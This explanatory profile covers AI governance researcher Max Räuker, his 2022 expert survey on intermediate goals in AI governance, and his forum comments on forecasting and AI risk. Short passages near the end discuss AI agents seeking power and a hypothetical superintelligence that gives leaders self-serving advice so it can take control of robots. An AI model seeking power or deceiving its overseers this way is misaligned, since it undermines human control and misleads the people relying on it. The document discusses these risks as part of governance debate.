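# Max Räuker: from cognitive science to AI governance

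## Max Räuker's career, and the interpretability survey by Tilman Räuker

Max Räuker is an AI governance researcher and a programs manager at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where they work on the EU team's research fellowships and research hiring. AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, and the study of them. Räuker started out in cognitive science. In 2022, while at the think tank Rethink Priorities, Räuker and Michael Aird surveyed AI governance experts, and Räuker later co-founded a magazine on AI policy. Räuker also comments as MaxRa on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good.

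Most public information about Max Räuker's career comes from a one-paragraph staff biography, LawAI's *Max Räuker*. It gives no dates and seems to work backwards from the present, but only the first and last steps are clearly placed. Other sources supply a few dates, and the order of the middle steps below is a best guess.

### The post at LawAI

LawAI describes itself in a call for applicants, *Winter Research Fellowship (EU Law)*, as an independent think tank that researches and advises on the legal problems AI raises. Räuker is in charge of fellowships that bring lawyers and law students into that work for a season. The *Summer Research Fellowship (EU Law)* is open to legal professionals, law students and academics. Fellows get a mentor and help with career planning, and they apply legal thinking to current governance questions alongside policymakers and researchers. Applications for the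 next round close on 29 January 2027. The winter fellowship is similar but focuses particularly on the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to LawAI, former fellows have gone on to leading AI companies, universities, think tanks (including LawAI) and the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable general-purpose models.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* is representative of the institute's research on EU law. It examines Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, which requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, to track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The scope of this duty is legally uncertain. If "serious incident" is read narrowly, a company could have a bad failure and no obligation to report it. LawAI argues for interpreting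 the term in light of the law's purpose and for stronger incentives to report voluntarily. Otherwise, regulators may not learn enough to enforce existing rules.

Räuker helps find and support the people who do this sort of research. The biography lists no legal research by Räuker.

### Cognitive science at TU Darmstadt

The earliest work listed in the biography is cognitive science research at TU Darmstadt, a technical university in Germany. Max Räuker's EA Forum profile also lists a background in cognitive science and biology, and research on metacognition and confidence judgements.

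Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and confidence is the part of it that psychologists can most easily measure. In a typical experiment, a person makes many quick choices, such as which of two patches on a screen contains more dots, and rates how sure they are of each. The researcher then compares the ratings with the answers to assess two separate abilities. The first is calibration, the match between average confidence and average accuracy. Someone who reports 90 percent confidence and gets 70 percent of the answers right is overconfident. The second is the ability to tell one's correct answers from one's mistakes. An overconfident person may still have this ability if their ratings drop when they are wrong. A person who gets 70 percent right and reports 70 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated on average, even if they can't tell which answers are wrong.

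Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, reviewed psychological and neuroscientific research on such judgements. People are fairly good at them. They often notice their own mistakes without feedback, and the confidence they report correlates with how well they perform. Yeung and Summerfield compared research on confidence with research on error monitoring, which is how people detect their own mistakes. They argued that the two abilities share a mechanism, because both draw on processing that continues in the decision-making systems after a choice. They also noted that nearly all the experiments in both fields used simple, discrete decisions, which is a narrow base for claims about the slow and messy judgements people make outside a laboratory.

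Neither the biography nor the forum profile names a paper from Räuker's time at Darmstadt, so it is unclear which of these questions Räuker worked on. The first dated point in Räuker's involvement with effective altruism is 2016, when by their own account they were at EAGx Oxford, one of the movement's regional conferences. No source gives dates for the Darmstadt research, so it could have come before, during or after the conference.

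### Surveys and fellowships in AI governance

Rethink Priorities is a think tank that tries to inform the decisions of funders and other organisations across several causes, as it explains in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Räuker's main work there was the 2022 survey with Aird, which went to 229 people who knew the field, according to Rethink Priorities' *Publications*.

Räuker was also a European Technology Policy Fellow with Talos, an organisation that trains people for careers in European AI policy. Fellows can spend part of their time inside a policy organisation. One, for example, works at CFG, a Brussels think tank, on turning advances in technical AI safety research into policy recommendations. LawAI doesn't give a host organisation or a year for Räuker's fellowship. An older copy of Räuker's forum profile already lists "EU tech policy fellow", and the comments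 in that copy still treat the EU AI Act as a draft. The Act became law in 2024, so the fellowship probably began before then. It could have come before or after the survey at Rethink Priorities.

Räuker co-led another expert survey, on gaps in AI governance, at Future Matters, a German non-profit that Justus Baumann, Vegard Beyer and Rosa Brandt founded in 2020. According to On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Future Matters*, the organisation uses systematic expert surveys and literature reviews to find policy opportunities that would have large effects and that few people are pursuing. It also sells or lends its skills in strategy and communications to groups that work on catastrophic risks, and it has had more than 90 clients in biosecurity, AI governance and climate protection. Asking experts what nobody in their field is doing is a direct way to find neglected work, though experts may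 overlook the same things. The only public account of the survey found is LawAI's biography of Räuker, which gives no sample size, questions or results, so there is no way to judge how well the survey dealt with that problem.

### Technical governance research at MATS

Räuker then moved closer to the technical side as a scholar in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors for a research project on AI safety. His project was on the technical governance of AI rather than on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.

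This is the part of AI governance that needs engineering as well as law and politics. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) read policy documents from public institutions in the EU, the US and China and examined whether the technical tools to carry them out existed. They found that governments often wanted things nobody yet knew how to deliver, and concluded that effective governance needs technical research and technically skilled people.

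A legislature can require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but if the available tests miss those abilities, a company can comply fully without making the public any safer. Two governments can agree to limit the computing power used to train a model, but each then needs a way to check what is happening inside the other's data centres. These tests and inspection methods might take years of research to develop, much longer than it takes to write the rules. Researchers in technical governance build these tools or find out which of them would work against a company or state with a reason to cheat.

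The biography gives no title or topic for Räuker's own MATS research, so it is not clear which of these problems it concerned.

### The AI Policy Bulletin

Räuker co-founded the AI Policy Bulletin, a digital magazine for work at the intersection of policy and frontier AI. The magazine existed by 18 April 2025, the date of its civictech.guide directory entry, *AI Policy Bulletin* (2025). Reletter's *AI Policy Bulletin Newsletter*, a catalogue entry from about the middle of 2026, indicates that the magazine's newsletter began two years earlier, around 2024. Reletter classes the newsletter as weekly, but 31 issues in two years is closer to one every three or four weeks. All issues are free.

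Each article argues for a policy position and opens with a short summary in bullet points. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, republished one of them, AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026), in April 2026. It concerns ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines used to print circuits onto chips. The Netherlands has restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment since 2023, and the article credits those controls with keeping China from building competitive AI chips. But Chinese manufacturers have been upgrading older ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips, which are behind the leading edge but good enough to speed up China's work on AI. ASML can also still sell some equipment to Chinese customers and service what they have. The article's case for tighter controls is that the machines matter more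 than any particular chip, because whoever has the machines can keep making chips.

Other recent pieces also take a policy many people already favour and argue that it is aimed at the wrong thing or will arrive too late. One argues that time is running out for the hoped-for "Brussels effect" in AI, where companies everywhere would adopt the EU's rules because they want access to its market, as many did with its data protection law, the GDPR. Another criticises deepfake policy for relying on detecting and labelling fakes, an approach that does not scale. A third is about "middle powers", countries that rent frontier AI systems they neither own nor control. Their efforts at "AI sovereignty" have focused mostly on where the computing hardware is, and the article calls for strategic reserves as well.

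Reletter names Nicky Lovegrove as the Bulletin's managing editor. Its list of the Bulletin's writers includes researchers with posts at Oxford and the Harvard Kennedy School, but not Räuker. LawAI also describes the co-founding as something in the past, so Räuker may no longer be active in the Bulletin. Räuker co-founded it before taking up the present post at LawAI, so if Reletter has the Bulletin's age right, that post began in 2024 at the earliest.

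### "Toward Transparent AI" and Tilman Räuker

A survey of interpretability research, *Toward Transparent AI*, is by a different Räuker: Tilman, writing with Anson Ho and with Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, both of MIT. Published in 2022, it reviews more than 300 works on inner interpretability, which explains a neural network by studying its internal parts, not only its inputs and outputs. The survey sorts methods first by the part of the network they help to explain: weights (the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another), single neurons, subnetworks, or latent representations (the patterns of activity in which a network encodes information). To study weights, a researcher can hide as many as possible while the network keeps its performance on one subset of the data. The remaining weights are the ones that subtask needs. To study a neuron, a researcher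 can switch it off and see what the network gets worse at. If the neuron detects dogs, the network should get worse at recognising them. The survey also sorts methods by when they apply. Intrinsic methods make the network easier to study during training, while post hoc methods are used after training. One recurring obstacle is "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and so can lead to wrong or incomplete explanations. Tilman Räuker and colleagues called the field "largely unproductive" and wanted more work on diagnostics, debugging, adversarial tests and benchmarks, so that engineers could put the methods to practical use.

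The bibliography *Tilman Räuker* on csauthors.net lists the survey, which appeared at a 2023 IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and four papers from 2023 and 2024 on mazes. Three of these examine how transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, represent a maze internally while solving it, and the fourth describes a software library for generating mazes. By April 2026 Tilman Räuker was co-director of Pivotal Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety, and gave a talk in Berlin, *Talent Needs in AI Safety*, hosted by Safe AI Germany (SAIGE). The two careers are easy to confuse because both people work on AI-related research fellowships, but Max Räuker's biography at LawAI includes no interpretability research, maze papers or post at Pivotal.

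## The 2022 survey on intermediate goals in AI governance

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had supported work on AI governance since about 2015. It couldn't find enough projects that met its bar, partly because nobody could tell it with much confidence what those projects should be trying to achieve. It commissioned the survey to help with this problem, and Max Räuker and Michael Aird ran it at Rethink Priorities.

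### Strategic clarity

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, described the problem in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). Muehlhauser wrote as a longtermist, someone who thinks that the effects of our actions on the far future should count for a lot in what we do now. He guessed that there were only a few thousand longtermists worldwide, and few of them had the interests and skills for AI governance.

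A funder can get around that shortage by paying people who have other motives. An engineer who wants to stop thieves from copying AI models can be useful without having a view about the far future. But the funder then has to know which aims are worth funding, and Muehlhauser thought Open Philanthropy lacked the "strategic clarity" to know this. Its staff often couldn't tell whether a given aim would do much good, or whether it would do more good than harm.

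The risk of harm is easy to underrate. A campaign to slow down AI development, for example, helps if the extra time goes to safety research, but makes things worse if it holds back the careful companies and lets careless ones take the lead. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible aims with other veterans of the field, and they disagreed even about whether faster or slower progress in AI would be safer. There was perhaps less agreement than a few years earlier, though Muehlhauser noted that this could be because the field had more veterans by then, and so more opinions.

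Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to improve matters through research, without clear success. Such research has to be correct, convincing and thorough enough to act on. Asking everyone who has thought about the problem takes much less effort.

The survey can show where experts agree and disagree, but experts can agree and be wrong, and a funder can have good reasons to back a goal that most experts doubt. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy didn't need a consensus before it spent money, but took the lack of one as a sign that the underlying questions were unresolved. How much clarity a survey brings depends on how good the experts' reasons are.

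### Intermediate goals and theories of victory

Aird and Räuker defined an "intermediate goal" as a goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is more specific and easier to act on than a high-level goal, such as reducing the risk of an existential accident with AI, but less so than a particular intervention. Rethink Priorities illustrated this with two goals from global health and development: better or cheaper malaria vaccines, and higher literacy in Sub-Saharan Africa. Neither goal specifies an intervention, but a charity that has settled on malaria vaccines can start comparing ways to get them, which it couldn't do with a goal like "improve global health".

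An AI example comes from *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, which John Wentworth posted in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with a lot of discussion of AI risk. The high-level goal is to lower the risk of human extinction from AI. One of Wentworth's intermediate goals is to make AI companies liable for the damage their systems cause. One intervention towards that intermediate goal would be a class action lawsuit on behalf of people harmed by a language model's false statements.

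The survey also asked about respondents' "theory of victory", meaning the main high-level plan they would propose for getting humanity through the development and use of transformative AI with lasting good results. Transformative AI is AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Unlike a high-level goal, a theory of victory includes how to reach the desired outcome.

People with different routes in mind can rate the same intermediate goal very differently. One respondent might hope that governments will jointly hold back the most capable systems until researchers can show they are safe. This person will want inspection methods that let each country check the others' data centres. Another might hope that one careful company will get to transformative AI first and use it to protect everyone else. This person may care more about that company's security, and may even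 oppose a treaty that slows it down. If a survey collected only ratings of goals, readers could see that these two people appear to disagree but not why.

### Design and publication

Aird and Räuker sent the survey in October and November 2022 to 229 people they had reason to believe were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance. They received 107 responses, a rate of 47 percent. As Rethink Priorities lists them, the questions covered

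- the respondent's theory of victory,
- how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals,
- what other intermediate goals they would suggest,
- how high they thought the risk of existential catastrophe from AI was (human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects), and
- when they expected transformative AI.

Asking about funding made sense because a funder had commissioned the survey. If respondents had been asked how important each goal was, they could have called nearly all 53 important. Deciding whether to fund a goal also involves judging whether anyone can make progress on it, whether it already has enough money, and whether pursuing it might backfire. But a single rating combines all of these judgments, so two people may oppose funding a goal for different reasons, one because they think it is hopeless and the other because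 they think it is already well funded.

The last two questions help with this because the same people gave both their ratings and their views on risk and timing. An analyst can check, for instance, whether respondents who expect transformative AI soon prefer different goals from those who expect it late. If they do, part of the disagreement about goals comes from disagreement about timelines, and better forecasting could reduce it.

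Aird and Räuker announced the survey on the EA Forum on 17 March 2023 but left the findings out of the post. Readers had to request access to a folder to see them, for reasons given in the report's section on sharing its information. Aird later said that every request had been successful, generally within 24 hours. In July 2023 Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because Aird's view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because the folder had apparently reached the limit on how many individuals it could be shared with.

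Rethink Priorities still expects readers to follow the policy on sharing, so the findings stay in the folder. They cover which goals respondents liked or disliked, which theories of victory they proposed, how high they put the risk and when they expected transformative AI. The results are harder to debate openly when people can't freely repeat them, and a survey meant to help a whole field think more clearly would benefit from that debate. For comparison, GovAI's *New Survey*, which announced a survey of experts on the safety and governance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks), came with the full statements, details of the method and the names of the 33 participants who had agreed to be listed.

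### What 107 responses can support

A response rate of 47 percent is respectable for a long questionnaire sent to busy people, but 122 people did not respond, and their views could matter a lot.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 64 of the 107 respondents (60 percent) favour funding some goal. The share of all 229 invited people who favour it could then be anywhere from 28 percent (64 people), if all 122 non-respondents oppose it, to 81 percent (186 people), if they all favour it.

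If *r* is the fraction of invited people who respond and *p* is the fraction of respondents who favour a goal, the share of everyone invited who favour it lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). That range is 1 − *r* wide, or 53 percentage points in this survey, whatever the respondents answered. Even if all 107 respondents had favoured a goal, they would make up only 47 percent of those invited. Without some assumption about the people who didn't answer, no result from this survey could prove that most of the invited experts supported any goal.

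A poll's usual margin of error doesn't solve this. It accounts for chance variation in random samples, and because these respondents chose to answer, they weren't a random sample of the 229.

These are worst cases, and it is unrealistic to expect all 122 non-respondents to disagree with the respondents. The survey is much more informative under a milder assumption. If support among non-respondents is within ten percentage points of support among respondents, between about 54 and 65 percent of all 229 experts favour the goal in the example. A majority of the 229 favour it as long as at least 51 of the non-respondents do, which is 42 percent of them. For a goal that 95 percent of respondents favour, the required share among non-respondents is far lower, so strong agreement among respondents is still good evidence of majority support.

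Comparisons between goals may also be more reliable than the level of support for any one of them. If the people who didn't answer are a bit more sceptical about everything, counting them would lower all 53 ratings and leave the order much the same. But the order could be wrong if their views differ more on some goals than on others. For example, government officials might have less time for surveys and also know better which policies could pass.

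Even if all 229 people had responded, rather than 107, they might not have been the right people to ask. It makes sense to ask people who know the field to rate goals. But people who think the danger from AI is small seldom spend their careers on it, so this group will probably give higher estimates of existential risk than a broader group of AI experts would. The list may also miss people with useful practical knowledge. Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, weren't sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. Some of them could know a great deal about how a ministry or a chip company works but not be thought of as experts on longtermist AI governance.

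### Polling experts or reasoning from the end goal

A better sample probably wouldn't have satisfied Wentworth. In a comment on the 2023 post, a reader asked about research on broader strategy, including which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Wentworth apparently wrote the reply, since the question was addressed to the post's author. The reply was that finding good intermediate goals is valuable, but a survey is not the way to do it. Aird and Räuker's survey isn't mentioned, though the description fits it.

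Wentworth proposes starting from the end goal, such as not dying because of AI, and working backwards to identify what would have to happen and what stands in the way. Researchers would then look for flaws in their own ideas and gather information widely to see what options exist. This is meant to uncover goals and obstacles that nobody has thought of yet. A poll of existing opinion is poorly suited to that, because if no respondent has worked the problem out, the average of their answers won't contain the solution.

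Wentworth's post illustrates the method with its case for liability. To avoid a catastrophe, a company must at some point decline to release a dangerous model. Many people are building tests to identify such models. Wentworth expects that when a model fails a test, the company will hold some meetings, adjust the model until it passes, without fixing the underlying fault, and release it anyway. The obstacle is therefore that the company has no internal process that can block a release. Companies that have already lost expensive lawsuits over their products would have a reason to build one. This makes liability the intermediate goal and lawsuits the way to pursue it.

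This is more useful than a high score on a questionnaire because readers can see each step and disagree with it, as several did. One worried that companies would avoid whatever courts punish, at the expense of actual safety. Another compared some of the proposed lawsuits to suing Adobe because teenagers use Photoshop to make fake driving licences, and predicted that such a rule would ruin the software for everyone. Wentworth answered that if a product does more good than harm, the company can pay for the harm and still be better off.

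That exchange also counts in favour of surveys. One person reasoning backwards from an end goal can produce a neat argument with a bad step in it, and the quickest way to find that step is to show the argument to people who know other things. Aird and Räuker presented 53 goals to 107 such people and invited them to add more. Although a goal's popularity doesn't show that it is a good one, the responses can show which goals experts disagree about, and those goals most need careful argument of Wentworth's kind.

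Rethink Priorities gave fairly modest purposes for the survey. The results could widen the range of options people consider, help them judge how much attention each goal or theory of victory deserves, and direct later research. Wentworth's objection applies most to the second purpose, which relies on the respondents' judgement being good, and barely applies to the first or third. Wentworth also accepted that surveys can create common knowledge, where people in a field know what their colleagues think and know that their colleagues know it too. This has some value in a field where one of the main funders needed hundreds of hours of conversation to find out what people thought.

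### After ChatGPT

The survey's known uses mostly fit the first purpose. Commenting on Rethink Priorities' announcement on LessWrong, a reader exploring AI governance called the list of goals and responses a valuable collection of ideas and recommended it to newcomers. One of the survey's authors replied that two training programmes for people entering AI governance or related work had put the report on their reading lists, and described it as a "201 level" overview, one step up from an introduction. Teachers can find a list of 53 goals helpful even if the ratings are wrong, so this is evidence that the survey maps the options well, but not much evidence about whether the respondents chose well among them.

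The same author conceded that the survey was dated. Aird and Räuker ran it just before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT and the events that followed made governments much more willing to act on AI, and the author warned that later readers might notice odd omissions. The ratings are probably more outdated than the list. An expert who saw little point in funding work towards some law in October 2022, because no legislature would consider it, could have come to support that funding within months while holding the same view of the law. The author suggested that a follow-up might come in a year or two.

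A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders included two questions that closely resemble ones from 2022. Respondents had attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, and the organisers published the answers of the 59 who consented. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The median year by which respondents thought artificial general intelligence was as likely as not was 2033. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence as AI able to fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, a definition that is easier to check than a comparison with the industrial revolution.

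The 2026 survey asked about priorities in much less detail. Attendees rated whether broad categories of risk should get more or less effort, on a scale from "much less" to "much more", and picked up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort on the danger that people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top of the fields, and technical safety research came tenth out of 14. A funder could use these answers to choose an area to look at, but not to decide what to try to achieve there, which was the purpose of the 2022 survey's 53 goals.

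The 2026 results show why it helps to collect views on timing as well as priorities. On average, attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. But those who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less.

Commenters raised concerns about who had answered the survey. One argued that attendees predictably favoured more work on AI-enabled seizures of power, because the organisers had invited them partly for sharing a certain outlook and then given them memos urging such work. An organiser agreed that there was an effect but thought it was small, because many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos.

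## Räuker's public views on expert judgement and AI risk

Räuker's published views on these subjects appear in forum comments rather than papers. Räuker posted the comments below on the EA Forum as MaxRa, in mid-2023 and late 2025. Each is a reply to something another person wrote, usually a few sentences or bullet points long, and Räuker introduced one set as "random thoughts". Some of these views may have changed since.

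### What to ask experts

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute shared results from its recurring survey of a panel of AI experts. Räuker liked its summaries of the experts' reasoning but encouraged the institute to focus less on numbers and more on finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger disagreement. He doubted that experts are well enough calibrated for their timeline forecasts to be very informative. If he is right, the part of his 2022 survey with Aird that asked when respondents expected transformative AI is also less informative.

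Suppose an overconfident forecaster gives each of 20 events a 90 percent chance and only 12 happen, where good calibration would mean about 18. One common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and average the results, so lower is better. The overconfident forecaster scores (12 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.33. Someone who knew nothing and put every event at 50 percent would score 0.25. So a badly calibrated expert can be a worse guide than someone who admits to knowing nothing, at least for anyone who takes the numbers at face value.

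If readers know the error, they can correct for it, here by treating "90 percent" as 60 percent. But transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check an expert's record on that question. The best available substitute is their record on smaller questions about AI.

Someone from the institute replied that numbers and cruxes seemed closely connected, because the answer to a "cruxy" question is especially worth knowing. Räuker largely agreed, and added that asking for numbers about concrete events keeps experts from getting lost in a vague story. But experts aren't used to thinking in terms of cruxes, and Räuker seems to have worried that they leave out considerations other people would find decisive. For example, an expert might answer "2035" without mentioning the electricity shortage the estimate depends on. The panel already asked for a rationale with each question, but Räuker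 recommended adding an optional final prompt for anything else that would help people understand the topic.

Räuker also suggested asking experts for forecasts conditional on specific interventions. Say an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent without a licensing law and 7 percent with one. The difference is more useful to a legislator than either figure, and it might be about right even if the expert is too pessimistic overall. The doubt about calibration still applies, though. The difference can also mislead because governments that pass such a law probably already take the risk seriously, and the expert may be crediting the law with the effects of that concern.

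### The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

Räuker had himself taken part in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, an expert forecasting exercise that the institute ran from June to October 2022. It ended around the time he and Aird sent out their own survey. The 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast long-term risks, answered dozens of shorter-run questions, and could earn money by persuading one another.

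Few participants changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent, and the two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI.

Räuker described taking part in the tournament in the discussion under the announcement, which the Forecasting Research Institute posted on 10 July 2023. Räuker had engaged less than they wanted to, mostly because of the effort. One initial forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes. Reading up on an unfamiliar field was slow, and Räuker thought GPT-4, which came out after the tournament, would have helped. Räuker recalled that feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive. By then Räuker had forgotten the question and had only their own notes to go by. Many of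 the other participants' notes seemed hastily written and were hard work to read.

Räuker thought teams of about three to five people would have been more engaging than a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and liked the idea of having experts answer only questions in their own field. In a second comment, Räuker said they had kept going anyway because they had committed to it, they wanted the world to have more forecasting, and there was prize money. Another commenter said that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

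It isn't surprising that few people changed their minds with so little real discussion, but better discussion may not be enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who disagreed about AI worked together to find their strongest cruxes, which is close to what Räuker recommended. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift their beliefs the most. Answering one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one. Neither side moved much towards the other during the study.

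This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that finding cruxes will soon produce agreement. It matters less for Räuker's advice about surveys, since a funder can learn from the reasons for a disagreement without resolving it. The 2030 limit also excluded any crux that will take longer to settle.

### How well the experts did

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's shorter-run questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall and both had underestimated progress in AI.

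That supports Räuker's doubt. Averaging many experts' forecasts reduces random errors, but not an error that most of them share. AI advanced faster than the 2022 forecasts implied. Correcting for this now is risky too, because many experts have since moved their forecasts earlier, perhaps too far.

But both groups did substantially better than educated members of the public, so the experts' forecasts did contain information. The scoring also mixes AI with other subjects, such as climate technology, and covers at most three years, so it can't show how good anyone is at predicting events decades away.

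Some people who work on AI have done very well at forecasting. Ajeya Cotra, who assesses AI risk at the evaluation organisation METR, came third out of more than 400 participants in AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. One high finish is weak evidence about experts in general, because someone could place that high by chance. It is a bit stronger here because Cotra already had a reputation for thinking carefully about AI's future. Räuker's doubt seems right about the average expert in 2022, but too strong if it means that nobody's timelines are worth asking for. A survey could first score its respondents on short-run questions, then give more weight to those who did well.

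### Racing towards superintelligence

Max Räuker writes on their forum profile that they are "most worried about AI going badly for technical & coordination reasons". A technical failure would be an AI system that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In a coordination failure, companies or countries take risks they would all rather avoid, because each fears falling behind the others.

Räuker raised the second worry in a comment on 23 October 2025. Two days earlier, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had posted an interview on the forum, Luisa Rodriguez's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025). Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which competition between the US and China leads to superintelligence (AI that is much better than the best humans at everything) within a few years.

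Kokotajlo argues that such systems would soon need robots to act in the physical world, and that whoever built the robots first would gain an enormous advantage. In the fuller transcript from 80,000 Hours, he points to the Second World War, when US factories that had made cars expanded aircraft production by orders of magnitude. He guesses that superintelligent managers could transform an economy about five times as fast. If China did this and the US did not, he reasons, China would have a vast robot army and the industry to supply it, and the US would lose wars. The same would be true in reverse, so both countries would be under pressure to build robots. If leaders didn't see this at first, their superintelligent systems would work it out and tell them. He adds that even without the rivalry, investors who had made a fortune from superintelligence would pay for the robots to make more money.

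In Räuker's view, the step about leaders needed more thought. Leaders already believe in the abstract that AI is existentially important (Räuker's example was Putin, apparently since 2017) but don't really act on that belief. Advisers in both countries very likely make the case to them often, and Räuker wasn't sure that Trump, for instance, would trust a superintelligence much more than personal advisers. Räuker also questioned what a superintelligence would advise. Especially if built with today's methods, it would probably urge cooperation strongly and recommend at most limited racing, such as speeding up defensive technology.

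The first two objections work well against the idea that a correct argument is enough to persuade a president to act, but they are weaker against the rest of Kokotajlo's case. A leader who ignores a briefing may still react to satellite photographs of a rival's robot factories, and investors can act whether or not a president is convinced.

A superintelligence's advice on whether to cooperate would depend first on whether it was trying to help. Kokotajlo thinks nobody yet knows how to give these systems the right values, and a power-seeking system might recommend racing because that would put it in charge of the robots. Even an honest adviser might reluctantly recommend racing if the other side could easily break a deal in secret.

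Kokotajlo and Räuker are closer on this than the comment suggests. Räuker's quotation stops just before Kokotajlo says he hopes leaders will make a deal and develop AI more slowly. In war games run by Kokotajlo's team, players representing the US and China often wanted an agreement, but neither trusted the other not to run a secret data centre. Kokotajlo therefore wants much more money spent on devices that track AI chips and check what they are doing. By July 2026 his team had published a proposal called *AI 2040: Plan A*, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce a second interview on how the two countries could agree to slow down. If the two countries can verify a deal, Räuker's cooperative adviser becomes more plausible but less necessary.

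### Money as a comparison for power-seeking

A comment from around June 2023 concerns the technical worry that a capable AI agent might seek power whatever its final aims are. Many arguments about AI risk reach this worry from the observation that power is useful for almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes such agents roughly as systems with goals and beliefs about the outside world that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals.

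Räuker was replying to a passage, whose source is unclear, that used humans as a counterexample. According to the passage, few people spend their lives trying to become immortal or omnipotent, even though either would help us reach some of our goals. Räuker thought wealth was a fairer comparison, since it is arguably as close to omnipotence as a person can get and many people do pursue it. Lack of money also hinders most people's goals more than a short lifespan does. Räuker guessed that among the exceptions, perhaps the 10,000 richest people, at least 5 percent put serious money into living longer.

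Wealth is a better analogy than immortality because people can get richer, whereas nobody knows how to become immortal. The lack of people pursuing immortality might only show that they don't chase what they can't have. The wealth comparison makes some power-seeking look normal, but it doesn't show that an AI system would go as far as a takeover. Most people want more money without wanting all of it, and laws, other people and competing wishes limit what they will do to get it. Some also enjoy being rich for its own sake, which isn't the motive the argument attributes to AI.

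### Stigma and public concern

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, a contest essay from the end of May 2023, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that forecasts of AI progress overlook the public's capacity for moral outrage. Unemployment could provoke it, especially among lawyers, accountants and other professionals with the time and skills to organise, as could sexual uses of AI or violence by people who misuse it. Miller expected the stigma to spread from AI companies to anyone who dealt with them. Researchers would leave for other well-paid technical jobs, investors would sell, suppliers would withdraw, and governments would find it easier to pass bans, as they did with chemical weapons and human cloning. At the most extreme, Miller imagined spouses divorcing AI researchers and landlords refusing to rent to them.

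Räuker quoted that last passage and called such a broad and intense backlash "extremely unlikely", even if its supporters put all their resources into it. He argued that AI is too broad a category for that. If a company makes killer robots or offensive pornography, he expected people to blame that company and plenty of reasonable-looking AI developers to join in the condemnation. He also thought many other uses would clearly do more good than harm. In the discussion, Miller had compared AI with behavioural genetics, a field that activists had stigmatised. Räuker found this unconvincing because that field is small and poorly funded, yet never faced anything like the treatment Miller described.

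Räuker did expect people to become more worried. Another forum post from mid-2023 warned that the public might come to see talk of extinction as crying wolf if nothing terrible happened for a decade. Räuker thought it overwhelmingly likely that AI would remain impressive enough to prevent this. Even if research stalled, assistants, AI companions and automation would keep changing people's lives, and wider use would lead to more harmful incidents. Räuker mentioned a chatbot that had apparently played a part in a suicide, and took the rapper Snoop Dogg's bewildered remarks about AI as a sign that many people would come to feel the same way. A critic answered that people can think a technology carries some risk and still resist action against it, so long as they benefit from it and haven't seen a catastrophe.

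The clearest signs of public opposition in 2026 are about data centres. This only loosely fits Räuker's expectation that concern would grow as AI spread, because opponents complain of utility bills, water use and air pollution. People might object to a large factory on the same grounds, and someone who campaigns against a data centre can still use a chatbot.

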